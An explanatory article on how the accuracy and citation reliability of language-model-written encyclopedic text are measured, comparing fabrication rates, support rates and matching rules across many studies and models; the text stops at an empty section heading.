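# How accurately language models write and cite encyclopedic text, and what the figures of 20 to 30 percent measured

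## What an accuracy figure for cited AI text can mean

Language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can write text that resembles an encyclopedia article with footnotes. Researchers have measured how accurate such text is and how reliable its footnotes are, and many of their results fall between 20 and 30 percent. These figures measure different things: the share of factual questions a model answered correctly, the share of references it invented, the share of its statements that the cited sources did not support, and the share of a human-written article's facts that also appeared in the model's version.

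A figure near 30 percent can be the share a model got right or the share it got wrong, and studies of OpenAI's GPT-4 have reported both. None of the figures in this section can be converted into another. *Head-to-Tail* (Sun, Xu and colleagues, 2023) put about 18,000 short factual questions to GPT-4, which answered 30.9 percent of them correctly. *Hallucination Rates and Reference Accuracy of ChatGPT and Bard for Systematic Reviews* (Chelli, Descamps and colleagues, 2024) asked GPT-4 for medical papers, and 28.6 percent of the references it returned were made up. *An Automated Framework for Assessing How Well LLMs Cite Relevant Medical References* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) tested a later model, GPT-4o. Even with web search, about 30 percent of its statements were not supported by the sources it cited. The scores for shared facts come from *Wiki Live Challenge* (Wang, Xu and colleagues,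 2026), which compared AI-written articles with Wikipedia's.

### How a model comes to write a citation

A citation can go wrong in different ways depending on where the model got it. In *Attribution, Citation, and Quotation*, Schreieder, Schopf and Färber (2025) surveyed 134 papers on text with evidence attached. They mainly distinguished models that cite from what they learned in training from models that can draw on outside documents.

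In a closed-book setting, the model has only its training and cannot look references up. It writes a reference as it writes any other sentence, by predicting each piece of text from the pieces before it. References have a very regular format, which the model learns well, but it can still get the content wrong. When Niimi (2025), in *Hierarchical Memorization in Large Language Models*, asked GPT-4.1 for papers on a marketing technique, it returned a perfectly formatted reference to an article that does not exist. Some of the author names, the opening words of the title and the journal name each came from a different real publication, and the remaining details were fictitious.

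Language models cite well-known works more accurately. In a sample of 100 computer-science references, Niimi found that accuracy rose with the logarithm of the number of times a work had been cited, and that above roughly 1,200 citations the model reproduced bibliographic records almost word for word. The model needed far more repetition in the training text to get journals, volumes and page numbers right than to get titles and first authors right. The study covered one model and one field, but the pattern fits a more general argument in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025).

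Kalai and colleagues start from facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays. A person's birthday can't be worked out from their name, so a model has either learned it or has to guess. An old statistical method uses the share of items seen exactly once in a sample to estimate the share of cases the sample missed. Kalai and colleagues use it to estimate a minimum error rate. If 20 percent of the birthdays in the training text occur only once, a model that has completed only its first stage of training should get at least about 20 percent of birthdays wrong, even if the training text contained no errors. Page numbers are arbitrary in much the same way.

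A model that lacks a fact could still decline to answer, which evaluators call abstention. Kalai and colleagues argue that later training often discourages this because most tests give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model with a 10 percent chance of being right averages 0.1 points per question by guessing and zero by abstaining.

With search enabled, a model can look up web pages or documents before or while it answers. It usually receives the retrieved text, then writes its answer and marks the passages it relies on. Because the addresses come from a search engine, the model rarely cites pages that do not exist. In an earlier round of the medical tests, Wu, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *How well do LLMs cite relevant medical references?*, found that models without web access gave working addresses only 40 to 70 percent of the time, while GPT-4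 with search did not have this problem.

Even when a system searches, its sentence may not come from the page it cites. Some systems write first and look for sources afterwards. Even a model that already has the passages may answer from memory and then attach one that looks close enough, which Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024) call post-rationalization in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*. In an example from *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations* (Khan and Bhuyan, 2026), a model correctly named Heath Ledger as the Joker and cited the article on Ledger. When Khan and Bhuyan pasted four words of its answer into the plot summary of a Batman cartoon and asked again, the model cited the cartoon instead. Across three sets of Wikipedia-based questions, 9 to 15 percent of citations switched to the altered passage. The model, Qwen2.5-7B, is small, and the rate may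 well differ for larger ones.

A deep research agent is a system that runs many searches on its own and writes a long report with citations. In *Cited but Not Verified*, Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026) let agents make up to 150 calls to their search tools. At that scale, the hard part is keeping track of which page each fact came from. For the leading models in their comparison, at least 94 percent of the links worked, but the cited pages supported only 39 to 77 percent of the claims.

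### One sentence, several questions

Suppose a model's article on a lighthouse says "The lighthouse at Skarrow Point opened in 1871" and cites A. Dunmore, "Lights of the Northern Coast", *Coastal History Review* 12 (1998), pages 45–61. (The lighthouse, author and journal are invented.) An evaluator can ask five questions about this statement and its citation.

An accuracy figure can measure whether the cited sources exist. To check an article, the evaluator searches catalogues and databases. To check a web page, a program requests the address and records whether any text comes back. If the check finds nothing, the reference is probably fabricated, but the source may just be obscure. *Do Deployment Constraints Make LLMs Hallucinate Citations?* (2026) uses a separate label, "unresolved", for references that nobody can reliably confirm or rule out.

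A reference can point to a real publication but get its details wrong. Suppose a search finds an article with exactly the cited title, but it is by A. Dunmuir and from 1989, not by the cited author or from the cited year. Chelli and colleagues count a reference as fabricated when any two of title, first author and year are wrong, so this one would raise their fabrication rate. Under the rule in *CiteCheck* (2026), it would most likely be a "minor" error and not count as a fabrication, because the publication exists.

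An accuracy figure can measure whether the cited source supports the sentence. Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues proposed a test for this in *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models* (2021). A sentence passes if a reader who has the source would agree that, according to that source, the sentence is true. For example, "The lighthouse opened in 1871", cited to Dunmore, fails if Dunmore gives 1878 or never mentions an opening date. Wikipedia editors label a statement "failed verification" when they cannot find it in the cited source, whether or not it is true. Contradiction is much rarer than missing support. Wang and colleagues found that between 3 and 7 percent of statements contradicted their own sources, while at least about a third of every system's statements lacked full support.

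To judge whether a sentence is true, the evaluator needs evidence from somewhere other than the cited source, such as the harbour records. Rashkin and colleagues state that their test does not judge truth, and that the quality of the source needs a separate measure. Later work uses the terms less carefully. Onweller and colleagues call their third measure "Fact Check" and report it as factual accuracy, but the procedure compares each claim only with the cited page, so their 39 to 77 percent is a support rate.

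The answers to these four questions vary independently to a surprising degree:

| What the evaluator finds | Source exists | Details right | Supports the sentence | Sentence true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No such article; harbour records give 1871 | No | – | – | Yes |
| Dunmore's article gives 1871, but appeared in 1989, not 1998 | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Dunmore's article covers other lighthouses; harbour records give 1871 | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
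| Dunmore's article misprints 1817 as 1871, and the model copies it | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

In the third row, the sentence is true but the cited source doesn't support it, so a reader who already knows the date would notice a problem only by following the footnote. In the last row, the source supports the sentence, but both are wrong, which is why a good support rate doesn't prove accuracy. Wallat and colleagues also note that a wrong answer can correctly cite a document that contains false information. Writing about health information in *When fluency outpaces provenance*, Peng and Feng (2026) therefore also ask whether a source is adequate for the reader's purpose. They observe that a list of references often establishes only whether the sources exist, and sometimes doesn't establish even that.

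The share of citations that pass the early checks is the most that can pass the later ones. In *Evaluating the Citation Accuracy of ChatGPT-5*, the details were fully correct for 49.34 percent of citations to orthopaedic research. Nobody checked whether those papers supported the associated claims, so the authors treat the figure as an upper bound on how reliable the citations are. Web links don't always fit this order. *Prompt matters*, an evaluation of chatbot answers about a urological condition, has a category for links that lead to a different source from the one named, but to a page that still contains the information.

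Checking the sentence about 1871 cannot show what the article omits. If the lighthouse burned down in 1902 and the model's article leaves out the fire, every statement in the article may still pass every check. To count omissions, an evaluator needs a list of facts the article should contain, normally drawn from a human-written article on the same subject. Coverage is the share of those facts that appear in the model's text. A short article will score badly even if it is entirely accurate, and true facts missing from the human-written article do not raise its score.

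### Numerator and denominator

An accuracy percentage is the number of cases that meet some condition (the numerator) divided by the number that could have met it (the denominator). Most confusion about accuracy figures comes from the denominator.

Suppose the human-written article on the lighthouse contains ten facts, and a model writes five statements, four of which match facts in the article. Precision is the share of the model's statements that are right, here 4 out of 5, or 80 percent. Recall is the share of the facts it should have included that it did include, here 4 out of 10, or 40 percent. Coverage is a form of recall. If the model writes five more statements and two of them match further facts in the article, precision falls to 60 percent and recall rises to 60 percent, since both are now 6 out of 10.

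An accuracy figure also depends on what counts as "right", and low precision need not mean that the model invented its references. Chelli and colleagues gave GPT-4 the selection criteria of published medical reviews and compared its references with the papers those reviews had used. Of GPT-4's 119 references, 16 were in the reviews, a precision of 13.4 percent. Another 69 were real papers that the human reviewers had not included, and 34 were invented. The fabrication rate was therefore about 29 percent, although 87 percent of the references counted as wrong.

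Abstentions cause a similar problem. In the tests by Sun and colleagues, GPT-4 was right on 30.9 percent of questions and wrong on 19.7 percent; on the remaining half it answered "unsure" or gave no answer. Among the questions it did answer, it was right about 61 percent of the time. *AA-Omniscience* (2025), another test of factual knowledge, gives GPT-5 an accuracy of 39 percent and a hallucination rate of 81 percent. These add up to more than 100 percent because accuracy is a share of all questions, while the hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions the model did not get right. GPT-5 gave wrong answers to about 49 percent of all questions.

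### What to establish about a figure before using it

Schreieder and colleagues counted 300 different metrics in the papers they surveyed and found only two evaluation frameworks that more than one study had used. Two percentages with the same name therefore have no strong claim to measure the same thing. Before quoting or comparing one, a reader should find out:

- Which system and which version produced the text. A product can keep its name while the model behind it changes, and a commercial website adds hidden instructions that the researchers cannot see, a limit that *Hallucination Rate of Peer-Reviewed Citations Generated by Large Language Models* acknowledges for its own results.
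- The date of the test, which can be a year or more before the date of publication. The GPT-4 figures above describe a model from 2023.
- Whether search was on or off. A fabrication rate from a closed-book test says very little about a system that takes its links from a search engine.
- The prompt. Chelli and colleagues tried two wordings of each request and kept whichever returned more papers. *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents* (2026) cites fabrication rates from 18 to 95 percent in earlier work, depending on the model and on how the researchers asked.
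- The sample. Sun and colleagues asked equal numbers of questions about popular, middling and obscure subjects, and GPT-4 got 40.3, 33.4 and 19.0 percent of them right. The overall 30.9 percent is the average of the three, and a different mix would have moved it.
- The unit counted. Wu and colleagues found about 30 percent of GPT-4o's statements unsupported, but nearly half of its responses contained at least one such statement.
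- The rule for an error: how many wrong details make a reference a fabrication, and whether a source that is silent counts the same as one that disagrees.
- Who judged. Often it is another language model, a "model judge". In the 2024 tests by Wu and colleagues, GPT-4 did the judging and agreed with the majority view of three doctors in 88 percent of 284 cases. In the ChatGPT-5 study a single medical student graded each response, with no second reader.

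## Checking whether the cited source exists

To measure how often a model invents sources, evaluators have it produce references, search databases for each one and count those with no match. The measured rate depends heavily on how close a match has to be. In a 2026 audit of 69,557 references from ten models, 42 percent counted as fabricated under one cut-off and 17 percent under another.

### How a reference comes to count as fabricated

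Most studies ask models for a list of papers on a topic, which lets them cite famous works. Supplying a specific missing reference is harder. Topaz, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models*, removed one reference from each of 69 passages from published biomedical papers and asked the models to supply it.

The evaluator then searches for the cited title. No database holds everything, so most studies combine several. Topaz and colleagues used PubMed, which covers medicine, and Crossref, OpenAlex and Google Scholar, which cover scholarship generally. They found 548 real works from outside the biomedical literature in OpenAlex, many of which a search of PubMed alone would presumably have missed.

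Titles often don't match exactly, because models drop words and databases contain typos, so programs compute a similarity score. Xu, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *GHOSTCITE*, count the single-character edits needed to turn one title into the other, and treat a reference as real if the similarity is above 0.9 on a scale from 0 to 1. This allows one or two different words in a long title. The cut-off seems reasonable because only 0.4 percent of references from published papers scored 0.9 or below, compared with 50.3 percent of references written by models.

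Naser (2026), in *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters*, also checks authors and dates. A reference earns up to 60 points for its title, up to 20 for its authors and up to 20 for its year, and it needs 80 points to count as real. The title score depends on how many words the cited title shares with the real one.

These rules can give different results for the same reference. For the invented lighthouse reference, a search finds the exact title under a different author and year. Suppose the model gave no identifier, such as a DOI (the permanent code that publishers register for an article).

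| Study | Rule | Verdict on the lighthouse reference |
|---|---|---|
| Chelli and colleagues | Fabricated if two of title, first author and year are wrong | Fabricated |
| Naser | Fabricated if below 80 points | Fabricated (60 points) |
| Xu and colleagues | Fabricated if no title is more than 0.9 similar | Real |
| Topaz and colleagues | Fabricated if no title is at least 0.90 similar; a real title without a working identifier is a "partial match" | Partial match |

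A failed search does not prove that a reference is fake, because some real works are in no database. Xu and colleagues hand-checked 400 model-written references that their program had failed to match, and 392 were untraceable. The other eight included sources that were not papers and works that databases index poorly. That 2 percent error rate comes from a test in which about half of the references were fake. When the team ran the program on published papers, where nearly all references are real, more than half of the 2,530 references it flagged were real.

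### The first counts

Naser traces this line of research to Walters and Wilder's 2023 paper, *Fabrication and errors in the bibliographic citations generated by ChatGPT*. Walters and Wilder had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 write short literature reviews on 42 topics and checked all 636 references by hand. GPT-3.5 had invented 55 percent of its references and GPT-4 18 percent. Topaz and colleagues tested a version of GPT-3.5 again in 2026 with a different design and got a fairly similar figure, 61 percent.

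A year after Walters and Wilder's study, Chelli and colleagues counted 28.6 percent of GPT-4's references as fabricated. This does not mean that GPT-4 had got worse, because they asked only about surgery and other treatments for one shoulder injury, and their rule can count a real title as fabricated. GPT-4 had the lowest rate of the three models they tested, and the highest was 91.4 percent. Their figure of 13.4 percent for GPT-4's precision measured agreement with published reviews, not fabrication.

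In a 2025 experiment, Linardon and colleagues tested whether GPT-4o invents more references for less familiar mental-health disorders. It invented 6 percent of its references for major depressive disorder and 28 to 29 percent for less familiar conditions such as body dysmorphic disorder. The study's headline figure, "more than half", also includes real references that contain errors, which must make up a good part of the total.

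### Three large audits from 2026

Naser tested ten models, mostly the smaller and cheaper members of their families, on topics in structural engineering, climate science, biomedicine and AI. Fabrication rates ranged from 11.4 to 56.8 percent, and GPT-5-nano and DeepSeek-V3.1 had rates between 20 and 30 percent. When Naser recalculated the rates with a pass mark of 65 points, every rate fell, and two different models had rates between 20 and 30 percent.

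| Model | Fabricated, pass mark 80 (%) | Fabricated, pass mark 65 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 11.4 | 9.3 |
| GPT-5-nano | 23.3 | 17.8 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 28.9 | 14.0 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 33.5 | 11.8 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 45.3 | 16.7 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 47.2 | 23.8 |
| Mistral Small 3 | 48.3 | 18.1 |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 48.8 | 19.2 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 49.4 | 18.0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 56.8 | 22.8 |

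The lower pass mark seems more accurate for judging whether a source exists. Naser had another model, with web search, check 75 references that scored between 65 and 79, and it found 71 to be real. It also found 8 real works among 75 references that Naser had classed as fabricated. The sample is small and the checker was also a language model, but the result suggests that the true share of fabricated references across all ten models is much nearer 17 percent than 42.

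However, these rates probably understate how often references fail when models work from memory. When Naser asked for "seminal and foundational" papers, 55.0 percent of the references failed at the 80-point mark, and when he asked for "recent and influential" ones, 74.1 percent did. Both figures are well above the overall 41.7 percent, so the overall figure must include an easier task, most likely one in which the models picked five papers from a supplied list of real ones.

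A control prompt that told the models not to cite any papers produced no citations in 3,030 responses. Naser also concludes from this that models do not invent citations unless someone asks for them, but the result shows little more than that the models followed the instruction.

Xu and colleagues asked 13 models for references in 40 areas of computer science, checked about 332,000 of them, and found no match for half. DeepSeek had the lowest share of unmatched references, at 14.23 percent. GLM-4.5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Qwen3-Max had between 21 and 24 percent, while Kimi K2, Llama 4 Maverick, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro ranged from 42 to 59 percent. The other five ranged from 72 to 94.93 percent, with Tencent's Hunyuan the highest.

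The prompt in this study required exactly 10, 20 or 30 references and ruled out an empty answer, so a model that couldn't produce enough real references had to either invent some or disobey the prompt. It also asked for "realistic and credible" references, which a model could arguably interpret as permission to make some up. Xu and colleagues call their rates a controlled baseline, not an estimate of what happens in ordinary use.

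Topaz and colleagues recorded refusals separately, which matters for interpreting Claude Opus 4.8's result. It had the lowest fabrication rate of the 26 models, at 10.2 percent of all responses, but it declined to answer 52.1 percent of the time. Of the references it did supply, 21.3 percent were fabricated. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which seldom declined, fabricated 13.0 percent, and GPT-5.5 fabricated 14.5 percent. Ministral 3B, a very small model, had the highest rate, at 98.4 percent. In every family with models of several sizes, the smallest model found the fewest real papers with a working identifier.

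The overall rate in this audit was 55.4 percent, but that figure averages flagship and tiny models in proportions that nobody would use. The passages were also unusual because in 50 of the 69, the missing reference was itself a fabrication that had reached print, so there may never have been a real paper that fitted the gap exactly. When the models invented a reference, they seldom repeated the printed fabrication.

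### Why one DeepSeek model has three different rates

DeepSeek-V3.1 appears in all three audits, with fabrication rates of 29 percent in Naser's, 14 percent in Xu and colleagues' and 44 percent in Topaz and colleagues'. Other models' rates also vary between audits.

| Model | Xu and colleagues (%) | Naser (%) | Topaz and colleagues (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 14.2 | 28.9 | 43.9 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 45.8 | 33.5 | 48.1 |
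| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 59.5 | – | 50.6 |
| GPT-4o-mini | – | 45.3 | 83.4 |
| Llama 4 Scout | – | 49.4 | 81.4 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | – | 56.8 | 32.7 |

All three teams tested DeepSeek V3.1, so the version doesn't explain the difference between their results. Web search doesn't explain it either, because DeepSeek's rate was still only 14.7 percent in the half of requests that Xu and colleagues ran without search.

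The matching rule is a much better explanation. DeepSeek's 28.9 percent falls to 14.0 percent with Naser's lower pass mark, almost exactly the figure Xu and colleagues found. But if Naser's rule were simply stricter, Llama 4 Maverick should also have done better in the test by Xu and colleagues, and it did considerably worse. So the close agreement on DeepSeek is probably at least partly luck.

Subject and prompt must account for some of the difference. Xu and colleagues asked only about computer science and gave the model an example paper from each area. Naser's topics included structural engineering, where models do badly, and about half of his open requests were for papers from 2020 to 2025. Xu and colleagues also fell back on a general web search when the scholarly databases had nothing, which can only lower their rate. Naser supplied lists of real papers, which would have narrowed the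 difference.

Topaz and colleagues used a fairly lenient rule that did not count a real title with a wrong identifier as fabricated. DeepSeek's fabrication rate was still 43.9 percent, probably because the model had to supply one particular biomedical paper and could not choose a famous one. It is unclear why Claude Haiku 4.5 did better on this harder task. It declined 14.9 percent of the time, but even among the references it supplied, only about 38 percent were fabricated, against 56.8 percent in Naser's test. Nobody has varied rule, field and prompt one at a time on the same model, so the exact contribution of each is unknown.

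### Topic, date and fame

Models invent fewer references in fields that people write about a lot online. In Naser's test, the share of invented references was 26.6 percent for AI, 39.4 for biomedicine, 41.8 for climate science and 50.1 for structural engineering. Differences within one discipline can be even larger. In computer science, Xu and colleagues found average rates from 28.8 percent for computational linguistics to 80.2 percent for digital libraries, and DeepSeek's rate alone ranged from 2.6 percent in computer vision to 52.5 percent in a category for miscellaneous topics.

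All ten of Naser's models did worse when asked for recent papers than for older ones, by 12 to 24 percentage points, probably because new papers appear in few training documents, or in none if they came out after the training data ends. Xu and colleagues found that 27.6 percent of the references that models dated to 2000 were fake, compared with 98.75 percent of those dated to 2025. But the date on an invented reference is also invented, so the 2025 figure shows that models tend to put recent dates on fake references, not that someone who asks for a real 2025 paper will fail 99 times in 100.

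A paper's fame matters at least as much, as Niimi's finding about citation counts suggested. The real papers cited by the models Naser tested had median citation counts between about 360 and 1,130, depending on the model, while the typical paper in those fields has 50 to 100. A model that cites only well-known papers will have a low fabrication rate, but its reference list may not be much use to a specialist.

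Repetition helps to tell real references from fake ones, because a model tends to recall a real paper the same way each time, whereas its inventions vary. Naser found that only 16.5 percent of the titles that only one model produced were real, compared with 95.6 percent of those that three or more models produced. When the same model was prompted three times, 88.9 percent of the references it gave at least twice were real, compared with 28.6 percent of those it gave once. Filtering references this way will also discard some real but obscure papers.

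The number of references requested may also matter, though the evidence conflicts. In *Where Fake Citations Are Made*, Chen, Quan and colleagues (2026) asked nine downloadable models, most of them mid-sized, for 5, 10 or 15 references at a time. One model got 57 percent of titles right in lists of five and 33 percent in lists of fifteen. The first two references in a list were the most reliable. Xu and colleagues saw no consistent effect between 10 and 30 references, perhaps because most of the decline happens earlier or because their models were larger.

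Chen and colleagues found that error rates differed by less than 4 percentage points across eight citation styles. *Med-V1* (2026) seems to contradict this. When GPT-4o and GPT-5 wrote references in styles common in medicine, 61 to 83 percent led to a PubMed record, compared with 45 to 50 percent in the APA and MLA styles. But a reference that leads to no record may still be real, because some formats may give the search program less information to use.

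### Invented links and expired links

A web link needs a different test, because a page can disappear after a model reads it and before the evaluator checks it. In *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026) request each address and, if nothing comes back, look it up in the Wayback Machine, the Internet Archive's collection of saved web pages. They count a dead link as expired if there is a saved copy and as invented if there isn't.

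They applied this to ten search-enabled systems, whose answers contained 23,269 links. The share of dead links ranged from 5.4 to 18.5 percent, and the share of invented ones from 3.0 to 13.3 percent. Search access evidently does not always prevent made-up addresses, although Wu and colleagues had found that GPT-4 with search avoided them. Some of the ten systems must be writing at least part of their addresses from memory.

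Separating invented links from expired ones gives some idea of which systems invent links. OpenAI's deep research agent had 10.1 percent dead links, but about two thirds of those had once existed, as one would expect from a system that searches and sometimes gets an out-of-date result. For four other OpenAI models with search, none of the dead links had a saved copy. That looks like fabrication, although each model had only about 20 to 35 dead links.

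Overall, deep research agents invented 10.7 percent of their links, while ordinary search-enabled models invented 4.8 percent. Nearly all of that gap comes from Google's agent, which invented 13.3 percent of its links and produced almost three quarters of the links in its group. OpenAI's agent invented 3.5 percent, a lower rate than six of the eight ordinary models. Google's agent gave an average of 113 links per question, so a typical report would contain about 15 invented links, compared with one or two in a report from OpenAI's agent.

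Rao and colleagues describe their rates of invention as lower bounds, which is doubtful because the Wayback Machine has saved only part of the web. A real page that it never saved will count as invented once it disappears, which pushes the rate up. Their decision not to count links to sites that block automated requests as dead is better supported, because 99.7 percent of a sample of these links worked in a real browser.

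Dead links are also easy to fix. Rao and colleagues gave three models a small program that runs the same check, and let them replace dead links before finishing their answers. The share of dead links fell from 16.0 to 0.6 percent for GPT-5.1, from 6.1 to 0.1 percent for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and from 4.9 to 0.8 percent for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Between 10 and 20 percent of links still could not be classified automatically, mostly because of paywalls and blocking, though most of these seem to work. GPT-5-nano, a much smaller model, improved less because it kept proposing addresses that the program had already flagged.

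### Search-enabled systems and scholarly papers

Search helps with papers too, though how much depends on the product. *AI's Capability in Assisting Scientific Research in Physics, Astrophysics, and Cosmology I* (2026) compared three systems on literature searches in physics and examined the 641 references that a human expert had not already found. Gemini invented the most references, and ChatGPT Deep Research invented none. Of the ChatGPT Deep Research references, 78 percent were correct in every detail.

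Results for free chatbots look far worse. In *Errors in AI-Assisted Retrieval of Medical Literature*, Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave Grok, ChatGPT, Gemini, Perplexity and DeepSeek the abstracts of 40 articles from leading medical journals. They asked each chatbot for ten related references per abstract, 2,000 in all, and then asked it to confirm the identifiers. They classed 47.8 percent of the results as complete misses, ranging from 11.2 percent for Grok to 78.5 percent for Gemini.

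The 47.8 percent is the share of references that failed all four of Gao and colleagues' checks, which were whether the DOI, the PubMed number and the Google Scholar link were right, and whether the original article had cited the same paper. It is not a fabrication rate, because a real and relevant paper with three wrong identifiers fails all four checks unless the original article happened to cite it. Across all 2,000 references, the chatbots gave the right DOI for only 31 percent and the right PubMed number for only 19 percent. An audit of five chatbots, covered by ScienceAlert, scored how complete each reference was, and its median score of 40 percent isn't a fabrication rate either.

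Liu, Jin and colleagues (2026) ran the most recent test in July 2026 and reported it in *Do AI chatbots find what experts would?* They asked the web versions of GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Sonnet 5 for the original studies behind 20 new reviews by Cochrane, an organisation that assesses medical evidence. On average, 62 percent of the studies in an answer were among those that the Cochrane reviewers had included. Chelli and colleagues reported 13.4 percent for GPT-4 on the same kind of measure, called precision. The improvement is large even allowing for the different topics. Some of it may come from the chatbots finding the reviews online, although the prompt told them not to use reviews.

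The newest model in any of these studies is Claude Sonnet 5, released on 30 June 2026, so the studies contain no fabrication rates for models released in the second half of that year.

### Real papers with wrong details

As models invent fewer papers, errors in the details of real ones become a larger part of the problem. Among references that named a real paper and gave a working identifier for it, Topaz and colleagues found that the journal was right in 97.1 percent and the year in 95.8 percent, but the list of authors was right in only 51.7 percent. When the list was wrong, the model had typically got the first author right and made up the rest. Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both found real papers about 77 percent of the time, but Opus had the authors right in 79 percent of those cases and Sonnet in 29 percent. No model got every field right in more than 54.6 percent of its references.

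Chen and colleagues also found that the models they tested got authors wrong more often than titles, years or journals. A list of eight names offers more chances for error than a year does. Studies that check only the first author, such as Chelli and colleagues', will miss most of these errors.

A working identifier may belong to a different paper from the one cited. One model that Topaz and colleagues tested gave the exact title of a study on heart disease with the PubMed number of a paper on orthodontics. When *Med-V1* asked models to cite by PubMed number alone, every number led to a record. PubMed assigns numbers in sequence, so almost any number of the right length belongs to some paper and will pass a check that tests only whether the number works.

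Web search reduces errors in the details of a reference but doesn't eliminate them. *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents* gave GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash the title and first author of 931 real papers and asked for the full record in BibTeX, a standard format for reference data. With web search, the three models got 83.6 percent of fields right, but because a record has up to nine fields, only 50.9 percent of records were entirely correct. Most errors were omissions. The models left out 10.1 percent of fields, invented 1.8 percent and copied 1.0 percent from another work. The author field was correct 91 percent of the time when only the first surname had to match, and 80 percent when all the surnames did.

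Some of the errors affected a single field, usually a number. In other cases the authors, year, journal and DOI were all wrong, which suggests that the model had used the record of a different paper.

The models were less accurate on little-cited and recent papers, even though they ran searches for 97 percent of the papers. They got 92.7 percent of fields right for highly cited papers, 82.0 percent for little-cited ones and 65.0 percent for papers from 2025 and 2026. Accuracy fell most for page numbers, from 93 percent for highly cited papers to 41 percent for recent ones. Gemini's accuracy fell much less than that of the other two models, so the decline may be due more to search quality than to any fixed limit.

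Copying the official record is more accurate than having a model write one. In a second stage of the same study, a program fetched each paper's record from a bibliographic service and the model revised its entry to match. The share of completely correct entries rose from 50.9 to 78.3 percent, and the revision introduced errors into fewer than 1 percent of the fields that had been correct.

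## Checking whether the source supports the statement

A citation can be correct in every detail and lead to a real source that doesn't contain what the text attributes to it. To test for this, evaluators split the text into statements and compare each one with its cited source. The support rate is the share of statements that their sources support. In one 2023 study of search engines, support rates ranged from 11 to 90 percent, depending on the engine and on whether the researchers counted sentences or citations.

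### From a text to a list of verdicts

Most studies treat each sentence as one statement. Liu, Zhang and Liang (2023), in *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines*, did so for simplicity, because linguists have no clear definition of a single claim. The choice affects the result when a source supports only part of a sentence. For example, if an article says "The lighthouse at Skarrow Point opened in 1871 and burned down in 1902" and its source gives only the opening date, the sentence fails as one statement, but the part about the opening passes if the evaluator splits the sentence in two.

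Evaluators usually drop sentences that assert nothing about the world, such as "Would you like to learn more?" Liu, Zhang and Liang kept all other sentences, even obvious statements such as "The Pope is Catholic", because some readers may not know what others find obvious.

Next, the evaluator pairs each statement with its citations, which is much harder when one footnote follows three sentences than when every sentence has its own. The program that Onweller and colleagues wrote assigns such a footnote to all the uncited sentences before it in the passage, on the grounds that models often cite this way. *ResearcherBench* (2025), a test of research agents on questions about AI, counts a citation only for the claim directly before it and records the others as unsourced. If the cited page supports only the third sentence, Onweller's program counts three cited statements, two of them unsupported,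 while *ResearcherBench* counts one supported statement and two uncited ones.

The evaluator then fetches the source, which may be long. In the survey by Schreieder and colleagues, 43 percent of studies cited whole documents, 40 percent cited paragraphs and only 12 percent cited single sentences. A judge searching a whole document can miss the relevant line, and some programs cut pages short to save time. Onweller and colleagues used a model to judge whether a page was on topic, and gave it only 5,000 characters of the page, or roughly 800 words. A support check on text that short would miss anything further down the page.

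Liu, Zhang and Liang had people choose between three verdicts. A source gives full support if it contains everything in the statement, partial support if it contains some of it and the rest is missing or contradicted, and no support if it contains none of it. Automated studies mostly allow only yes or no. Onweller and colleagues give a statement 1 if the page supports it and 0 if the page contradicts it, doesn't mention it or leaves the judge uncertain. Their support rate therefore doesn't show how often a page contradicts the text.

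### Citation recall and citation precision

*Enabling Large Language Models to Generate Text with Citations* (Gao, Yen and colleagues, 2023) turned these verdicts into two scores for its benchmark, ALCE. Citation recall is the share of statements that their sources fully support. Citation precision is the share of citations that contribute to that support.

In symbols, a statement *s* has a set of citations *C*, and *c* is any one of them. The function φ(text, *s*) equals 1 if the text implies the statement and 0 if it doesn't. A small language model trained to recognise whether one text follows from another computes φ. The rules are:

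- recall(*s*) = 1 if *C* is not empty and φ(*C*, *s*) = 1, with all the cited passages joined together. Otherwise it is 0.
- *c* is "irrelevant" if φ(*c*, *s*) = 0 and φ(*C* without *c*, *s*) = 1. In other words, the passage can't support the statement alone, and the others don't need it.
- precision(*c*) = 1 if recall(*s*) = 1 and *c* is not irrelevant. Otherwise it is 0.

Citation recall for a text is the average of recall(*s*) over its statements, and citation precision is the average of precision(*c*) over its citations. Here is a three-sentence text about the lighthouse, with five invented sources:

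| Sentence | Cites | What the sources contain | Sentence supported | Citations that count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The lighthouse opened in 1871 and burned down in 1902. | A, B | A has the opening and B has the fire | Yes | 2 of 2 |
| Its lamp was visible for 18 miles. | C, D | C has the 18 miles; D is about another lighthouse | Yes | 1 of 2 |
| The county rebuilt it in 1905. | E | E has nothing about rebuilding | No | 0 of 1 |

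Citation recall is 2 out of 3, or 67 percent, and citation precision is 3 out of 5, or 60 percent. Source A counts toward precision even though it supports only half of its sentence, because source B is not enough without it. Source D doesn't count because source C is enough on its own.

Unlike coverage, citation recall ignores omissions, so an article that consisted of one sentence with one good footnote would score 100 percent.

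### Partial support, missing citations and unreadable pages

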